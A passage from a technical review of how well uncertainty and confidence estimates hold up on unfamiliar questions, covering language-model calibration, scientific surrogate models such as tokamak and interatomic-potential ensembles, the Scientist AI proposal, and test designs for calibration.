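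His other figures are more favourable. Accepting only answers above a certain confidence left 63.7% of the questions answered with 18 frames and 53.7% with 6 frames, with an error rate of about 9% in both cases. Although the median didn't move, enough answers fell below the threshold to keep the accepted ones about as reliable as before. The experiment isolates the effect of missing evidence, since the questions stayed the same, but it shows little about subjects that are new to the model.

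### Whether training for calibration carries over

Training a model only to give right answers doesn't teach it to state its confidence accurately, because a wrong answer gets the same reward at 99% confidence as at 20%. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 14% of mathematics questions right and had an ECE of 0.77, and that models trained by reinforcement learning on accuracy alone were also severely overconfident.

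A developer can instead make the reward depend on the stated confidence, for example by subtracting its Brier score. That score is proper, so for any given answer, the model maximizes its average reward by stating the true probability that the answer is right. But this rewards accurate confidence only on the training questions, so researchers have to test whether the model's confidence is also accurate on other questions.

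*BaseCal* (2026) reports that temperature scaling, the simplest correction, fails when accuracy differs between question sets, for example between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions. Temperature scaling has the same weakness with shifted images. BaseCal instead uses the base model, which is better calibrated before instruction tuning. It learns from unlabeled questions, so it doesn't fit the accuracy of any one set, and its calibration was more consistent on new sets.

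Probes work best on questions from the field they were trained on. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that they carried over reasonably well to other question sets in the same field, especially in mathematics, but not consistently from one field to another, such as from factual questions to mathematics. *Confidence Before Answering* similarly found that the gains from probes and from separate assessor models did not reliably carry over to programming and factual questions. These findings agree with what Kadavath and colleagues saw in 2022.

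Training the language model itself gives mixed results. *CritiCal* (2025) trained models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tested them on altered mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on confidence labels made calibration worse, while training on written critiques of the model's confidence improved it. This may be because a critique explains why an answer is doubtful, while a label only gives a number.

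*CALIBER* (2026) uses mathematics problems to train a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The trained model was then tested on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (both short factual questions). On GPQA and TriviaQA, it had a lower ECE than the best method that states confidence only once, at both 7 and 30 billion parameters. Its ECE was not consistently lower on SimpleQA. Some other methods were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones but had larger calibration errors. Noticeable miscalibration remained on the new subjects.

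The most favourable result comes from the smallest change of subject. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a confidence correction for multi-turn conversations on TriviaQA and found that it worked almost as well on other factual questions, including the school science questions in SciQ.

In all these tests, a new domain means one absent from the data used to fit the confidence estimate. The language model itself may know the material well. TriviaQA and SciQ have been public for years, and Michael and colleagues think models were probably trained on SciQ's answers. The tests therefore show whether a confidence estimate carries over from one subject to another, not whether it falls when the subject is new to the model. A more direct test would fit the estimate on questions about events before the model's training cutoff and apply it to questions about similar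 events after the cutoff.

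## How far can uncertainty estimates be trusted on new scientific questions?

Researchers usually know what data they trained a scientific model on, so they can test it on cases they know to be unfamiliar, which is rarely possible with a language model. In most of these tests, the uncertainty estimates rose on unfamiliar cases, but often by less than the errors did. The tests mostly put models in new conditions where the same physical laws held. There is much less evidence about questions that involve an unknown mechanism, and a proposed system called Scientist AI would have to answer those too.

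### Intervals for a new fusion machine

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Plasma with a tall, narrow cross-section can drift up or down into the wall, so the control system needs an estimate of how fast such a drift would grow. A detailed physics program takes about three minutes to calculate this growth rate, which is far too slow for control. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the program's results in 35 milliseconds.

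The data included 10,162 plasma states recorded at the Alcator C-Mod tokamak and 8,734 simulated states for SPARC, a newer design. The uncertainty intervals came from the spread of predictions across an ensemble of five trained networks and were not recalibrated. The extreme states in the table have an unusually elongated plasma or unusually high plasma pressure.

| Test states | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
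|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC, all | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, extreme | 81.4% | 88.7% |

The 90% intervals were too narrow on the extreme states, where they missed 18.6% of the time, nearly twice as often as they should. They did tend to widen on unfamiliar states, as the ensemble's spread had a rank correlation of 0.73 with distance from the centre of the training data. Error was also higher where the spread was larger, averaging 3.1 per second in the quarter of states with the least spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most.

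The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1,310 SPARC test states come from only 63 simulated trajectories, and states from the same trajectory resemble each other. If each trajectory counts as one independent case, the standard error of the coverage is about 4 percentage points, and larger for the extreme states alone.

These coverage figures appear to be for networks trained on both machines. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks only on C-Mod and applied them to SPARC states whose main parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. The average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 after training on both machines. The ensemble's average spread grew by a larger factor, from 7.6 to 24.3, and the ensemble flagged 67% of these states as unfamiliar, up from 12%. This is encouraging for deep ensembles, but the overlap in parameters makes the test milder than a full change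 of machine, and the test did not measure coverage.

All the "true" growth rates in the study came from the physics program, so the intervals leave out any error in that program. Even perfect coverage would show only that the intervals capture the ensemble's error in reproducing the program's results, not that the real SPARC will behave as the program predicts.

### Simulators for cars and wings

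Tangsali and colleagues tested networks that predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface. They trained the networks on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear, and tested them on notchbacks and estate cars. They recalibrated each method by multiplying its standard deviations by fixed numbers, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. The intervals below are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and the last two columns compare estate cars with fastbacks.

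| Method | Coverage on fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, recalibrated | Estate cars, recalibrated | Growth in pressure error | Growth in pressure uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 35% | 11% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 18% | 3% |
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 91.1% | 24% | 4% |

The ensemble's coverage on estate cars is better than in almost any other test of shifted data, but the coverage figure combines pressure with three friction measurements. The ensemble's errors grew more for pressure than for friction, and its uncertainty for pressure grew by only a third as much as the error. Recalibration can't correct this mismatch, because it multiplies the uncertainty by the same number for familiar and unfamiliar cars.

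Without recalibration, this ensemble of five networks covered only 68% of true values on familiar cars, while the five-network ensemble for C-Mod covered 94%. An ensemble's raw spread therefore has no fixed relation to its error, even without a distribution shift.

Tangsali and colleagues also predicted the airflow around wing sections. They trained on angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from about −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, then tested up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. They did not test an ensemble on this task. After recalibration on familiar angles, errors should typically be about one stated standard deviation. Beyond the training range, the root-mean-square error was 4.7 stated standard deviations for the Gaussian process and 2.0 for dropout. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 95% intervals would contain the true value about 33% of the time for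 the Gaussian process and 66% for dropout.

Dropout's intervals held up better partly because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles, so its error had less room to grow. The Gaussian process distinguished unfamiliar cases from familiar ones well, estimating higher epistemic uncertainty for a random unfamiliar case than for a random familiar one 91% of the time. So a method can detect that a case is unfamiliar and still give intervals that are far too narrow.

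Engineers often need a single quantity, such as a car's drag, instead of the pressure at each point. Uncertainty about drag depends on whether errors at different points add up or cancel. When Tangsali and colleagues calculated drag separately from each ensemble member, the standard deviation differed by a factor of 15 to 22 from the value they got by treating the errors as independent. For all three methods, the estimated uncertainty about drag was not consistently related to the actual error.

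### Forces between atoms

An interatomic potential calculates the energy of a group of atoms, and the forces between them, from their positions. Neural networks can learn to do this from quantum-mechanical calculations, and then run much faster than those calculations. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on about 4,300 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways, using resampled data, dropout, different random starting weights, or versions saved during a single training run.

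They then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10%. Errors for graphite and graphene grew under large deformations, but the ensemble's spread often grew too slowly, levelled off or even shrank. For diamond, most of the reference energies fell more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's average, whereas only about a third would if the spread were a calibrated normal standard deviation.

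Diamond's energy should rise when the crystal is stretched, but the ensemble's average prediction levelled off while its members' predictions stayed close together. One likely reason for this shared mistake is that every network used units with bounded outputs, like the sigmoid networks whose predictions levelled off in Rocha and colleagues' experiments.

Other studies of interatomic potentials mostly agree:

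- Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, found in four case studies that ensembles were often overconfident on unfamiliar data and needed recalibration for each system and architecture. Sampling the weights with Bayesian methods could give better estimates.
- *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) trained ensembles on liquid silicon and tested them on other temperatures, crystals, defects and surfaces. The ensembles were mostly overconfident, and their spread was hardly related to the error.
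- *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2023) is an exception. Its ensemble was better calibrated on a separate "sampling" dataset than on validation data, though its largest uncertainties were still too small.

Spread can be a poor guide to error even without a deliberate change in chemistry. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four networks on 3.76 million molecules held out from training. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.229. They also split the molecules at the median spread and labeled the half with more spread unreliable. These labels were right 57.6% of the time, while labeling every molecule reliable would have been right 60% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the split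 labels half the molecules unreliable when only 40% were. Random labels with the same split would be right 50% of the time.

One alternative is a small classifier that uses a network's internal features to predict whether the network's error will be below a threshold. It was right 71.6% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.039. Its Brier score was 0.182, compared with 0.24 for always giving the overall share of reliable predictions as the probability. But the classifier learns from known errors, so it may fail in a new area of chemistry for the same reason that probes of language models often fail in a new subject.

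### Compounds that chemists made later

Drug companies record when they run each experiment, so researchers can train a model on early results and evaluate it on later ones. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues did this with 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025). Seven of the tests measured activity against a drug target, and the other eight measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity. They divided each test's history into five periods, trained models on the first one, two or three, recalibrated them on the next, and evaluated them on the one after that.

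The drug-target data shifted more than the general-property data because chemists moved from one family of compounds to another. On the drug-target data, an ensemble of 25 networks was among the best-calibrated methods in 13 of 21 comparisons, and a plain network in 11. On the general properties, the ensemble was among the best in 13 of 24 comparisons and the plain network in 5. The ensemble's advantage was therefore smaller under the larger shift, the opposite of what the 2019 benchmark found on corrupted photographs.

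Friesacher and colleagues suspect that changes in the share of active compounds caused this. An ensemble's members all learn the share in the older training data, so averaging them can't correct for the change. Correcting for label shift probably wouldn't be enough either, because the families of compounds had changed too.

The predicted probabilities could be worse than a constant prediction of 50%. On the smallest drug-target dataset, a plain network trained on three periods had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) of 0.73 on the last period, compared with 0.69 for the constant prediction. Recalibrating the network with data from the period in between raised its NLL to 0.77. In an earlier test, a network trained on two periods had an NLL of 0.44 on the fourth, so the poor result on the last period could not have been predicted from that test.

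Recalibration improved the ensembles' calibration on 8 of the 15 tests. It helped less when the compounds used for recalibration were less similar to those in the final period.

### Materials that are new in name only

A test set can be new by some definition and still resemble the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Kangming Li and colleagues examined more than 700 tests in which the held-out materials had a chemistry or crystal symmetry that was missing from training. Models, including simple ones based on decision trees, did well on most of these tests. In most tests, the held-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, so the models only had to interpolate. Where the materials lay outside those regions, the models did poorly, and more training data helped little or even made them worse.

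That study measured accuracy and has no figures for coverage or calibration. But given its finding, good coverage on a "new" material may only show that the intervals work for interpolation.

The carbon study shows the opposite mistake, treating a new question as familiar. The positions of neighbouring atoms in the stretching test barely overlapped with those in the training data, even though 759 of the training arrangements were diamond. Whether a question is new therefore depends on the inputs the model uses, not on the name of the material.

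### What Scientist AI is meant to do

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. They want scientists to use it for research and developers to use it to estimate whether another AI system's planned action would cause harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. He said at the launch that it would give probabilities that an answer is correct instead of definitive answers.

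The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, data}) = \sum_T P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)\; P(T \mid \text{data}) .$$

This is the Bayesian average from earlier, but over theories instead of network weights. Theories get more weight the better they fit the data and the simpler they are. Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the average. The world model can also generate artificial questions for this training, so it isn't limited to questions people have already answered.

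Suppose a laboratory has measured the effect of a drug at doses from 0 to 1 and wants to know the effect at a dose of 10.

| Theory | Formula | Effect at dose 1 | Effect at dose 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $2d$ | 2 | 20 | 45% |
| Saturating | $2.2d/(1 + 0.1d)$ | 2 | 11 | 45% |
| Toxic | $2d$ up to dose 5, then the cells die | 2 | 0 | 10% |

Between doses 0 and 1, the theories differ by less than 0.05, which we can assume is too little for the laboratory to measure, so the data don't change the theories' probabilities. Scientist AI should assign a probability of 45% to an effect of 20, 45% to 11 and 10% to 0. In an ensemble of ReLU networks trained on the same data, the networks would probably continue the slope at dose 1 and all predict an effect of about 18 to 20.

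Bengio and colleagues argue that when several theories fit the data but give different answers to an unfamiliar question, the system should divide its probability among those answers. They also argue that its probabilities would approach the exact Bayesian ones as developers use more compute for training. Exact Bayesian probabilities are calibrated on average over possible worlds if those worlds occur as often as the prior assumes, so calibration in the actual world still depends on the prior.

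Bayesian inference also offers a weaker guarantee. If the true theory $T^*$ is on the list, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(T^* \mid \text{data}) \ge \delta \, P(T^*)$$

at every point as data accumulate. If the toxic theory is true and started at 10%, there is at most a 5% chance that its probability will ever fall below 0.5%. A cautious user could therefore check what every theory above 0.5% predicts. Bengio and colleagues used reasoning of this kind in 2024, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, to derive limits on the risk of harm. The guarantee keeps the true theory from being ruled out, but it doesn't make the stated probabilities calibrated.

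The 2025 paper is an argument and a research plan, so it doesn't include calibration tests of a working system. Evidence from existing models is indirect, and its relevance depends on what is new about the scientific question.

### New conditions under known laws

Some questions apply known laws to untried conditions. In the drug example, the laboratory would already know that the effect saturates and would only need its size at dose 10. The studies of fusion, cars, wings and carbon crystals are all of this kind, because the same equations produced both the training and test answers.

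Uncertainty estimates are often useful for deciding which predictions on new scientific questions to check, although the silicon study shows that even this can fail. Their exact probabilities are less reliable. After recalibration, 95% intervals for estate cars contained the true value 91 to 95% of the time, but the intervals for wings just 2.5 degrees outside the training range were far too narrow. The size of the change in conditions is a poor guide to which result to expect.

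Users can still check the uncertainty estimates, however, by calculating the right answer for some of the new cases. A hundred runs of the fusion program would take about five hours on one processor core. If the cases were independent, users could estimate the coverage of 90% intervals from those runs with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

### A changed or unknown mechanism

In other questions, such as the drug's toxicity, the outcome depends mainly on a process that didn't matter in the training data. The 10% probability of toxicity came entirely from the prior, and no number of measurements below dose 1 could improve it. It is a good estimate only if about 10% of comparable drugs turn out to be toxic at higher doses.

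The fusion study illustrates how a missing mechanism could mislead an ensemble. Older, faster formulas treat the plasma as a rigid body, but the currents in a real plasma rearrange as it moves, which can change the growth rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Suppose a team trained five networks on results from a rigid formula that gives a growth rate of 200 per second when the true rate is 400. All five would predict about 200. Their agreement would make the intervals narrow despite the formula's error, because the ensemble's spread reflects only how well the networks learned the formula.

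None of the tests of scientific models above changed only the mechanism. The drug-discovery data come closest, because new families of compounds may act in new ways, but the share of active compounds changed as well. There is therefore no good measurement of how well calibrated any method is when the mechanism changes. The argument from two worlds with the same training data also implies that no method can guarantee calibration in such cases without a correct assumption about the mechanism.

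### An answer outside the hypotheses

The true explanation may also be missing from the list. If toxicity were not on the list, the system would give 50% each to effects of 20 and 11, and both answers would be wrong. Bayesian updating can't raise a theory's probability if it starts at zero. A theory can also be missing because the network that proposes theories never produces it, even if the prior gives it a nonzero probability.

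The system could reserve some probability, such as 5%, for "none of these theories". If all the theories predicted an effect and the experiment found none, that probability would rise sharply, and scientists would know to look for a new explanation. But before the experiment, the 5% is a guess about how often the list is incomplete, and it does not predict what the experiment will show if none of the theories is right.

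Evidence from existing models is discouraging. In the 2019 benchmark, even the best method often gave wrong predictions with high confidence for DNA from unknown classes of bacteria. Mehdi and colleagues cite a study of tungsten defects in which ensemble disagreement did not capture misspecification, the error that remains because no setting of the model's weights can reproduce the true energies.

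### Do explicit theories extrapolate better?

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that most of this evidence concerns the wrong kind of model. A neural network learns whatever features predict its training data, and those features may not predict well on different data. An explicit theory describes a mechanism, so it should hold wherever that mechanism still operates. In the drug example, the list of theories includes the possibility that the effect saturates, while an ensemble might never produce that prediction.

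Some evidence supports this reply. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues improved their predictions for SPARC by using a known physical relationship. Currents in the wall die away in about 15 milliseconds at C-Mod and 8 at SPARC, and this time affects how fast the plasma drifts. When they trained the network to predict the growth rate multiplied by this time, its average error on SPARC fell from 12.7 to 8.9 per second. In Rocha and colleagues' experiments on extrapolation, models whose form matched the true function also did better. But both results concern accuracy, and the fusion network had SPARC states in its training data.

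The same fusion study also contains evidence against the reply. The rigid formula is an explicit theory, but its average error on 847 plasma states was 31.7 per second, compared with 5.4 for the network. Its predictions were systematically too low for the most unstable plasmas, where errors matter most. The network did have an advantage, because it was trained on the detailed program that supplied the right answers. Still, an explicit theory extrapolates well only if it includes the processes that matter in the new conditions.

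More accurate Bayesian inference won't necessarily help. Near-exact averaging over network weights did badly on corrupted images, largely because of its prior, so the choice of prior can matter more than the accuracy of the inference. This doesn't refute the Scientist AI proposal, because a prior over theories about mechanisms might be better than one over network weights. But the networks that compute Scientist AI's probabilities could also fail on unfamiliar questions, as other networks do. Training them on artificial questions would help only if those questions resembled the real ones.

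The reply is plausible for new conditions under known laws, where the right theory is probably on the list. It has little support so far for unknown mechanisms, because the advantage of explicit theories depends on a person or system having thought of the right one.

### How to test on new questions

A claim that uncertainty estimates are calibrated on new questions is only as strong as the test supporting it. Four common test designs differ in what makes their questions new.

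| Test | What the model has not seen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Randomly chosen cases | Close relatives of the test cases remain in the training data |
| Holdout by family | Every case of one type | The type may be new in name only, or stranger than anything the model will meet in use |
| Holdout by date | Every case after a cutoff | One period may be unlike the next |
| Registered prediction | Results of experiments that nobody has run yet | Slow, and usually small |

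A random holdout measures calibration on in-distribution data, so it should not count as evidence about calibration on new questions. It can overstate even in-distribution calibration if nearly identical cases fall on both sides of the split. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the states from each plasma discharge on the same side.

Holding out a whole family is a harder test, but researchers need to check that the family really differs from the training data. In Tangsali and colleagues' study, notchbacks were a different body style from the training cars, yet pressure errors rose by only about 4 or 5%, and no method could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks. Estate cars did differ substantially from the training cars. In drug discovery, holding out whole chemical families can be too pessimistic a test, because chemists often develop new compounds from ones they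 already know.

Splitting the data by date comes closer to actual use, because the test set includes whatever mix of changes occurred. The split has to use the date of each experiment. Friesacher and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used publication dates, which may not reflect the order in which a company did the work. They also found that the best method in one period was rarely the best in the others, so testing with a single cutoff date is not enough to choose a method.

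Registered predictions are the strongest test. Researchers publish the model's probabilities before the experiment, so the results can't have leaked into the training data and nobody can adjust the model afterwards. CASP, a long-running protein structure prediction competition, works in a similar way by using structures that have not yet been published. The test of a language model on unsolved conjectures had the same advantage, because the model gave its probabilities before attempting the proofs. Researchers could also publish intervals for SPARC's plasmas before it runs, which would test the physics program as well as the network.

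The number of predictions limits how precisely a test can measure calibration on new questions. If 90% intervals are calibrated, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 20 independent predictions and 3 points with 100. Someone other than the model should choose the questions, since a model that picks its own may favour those on which it is overconfident.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of new question. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions concern new conditions and have 92% coverage, while the other 20 concern new mechanisms and have 50% coverage. Overall coverage would be about 84%, which looks like mild overconfidence even though half of the intervals for new mechanisms missed the true value.
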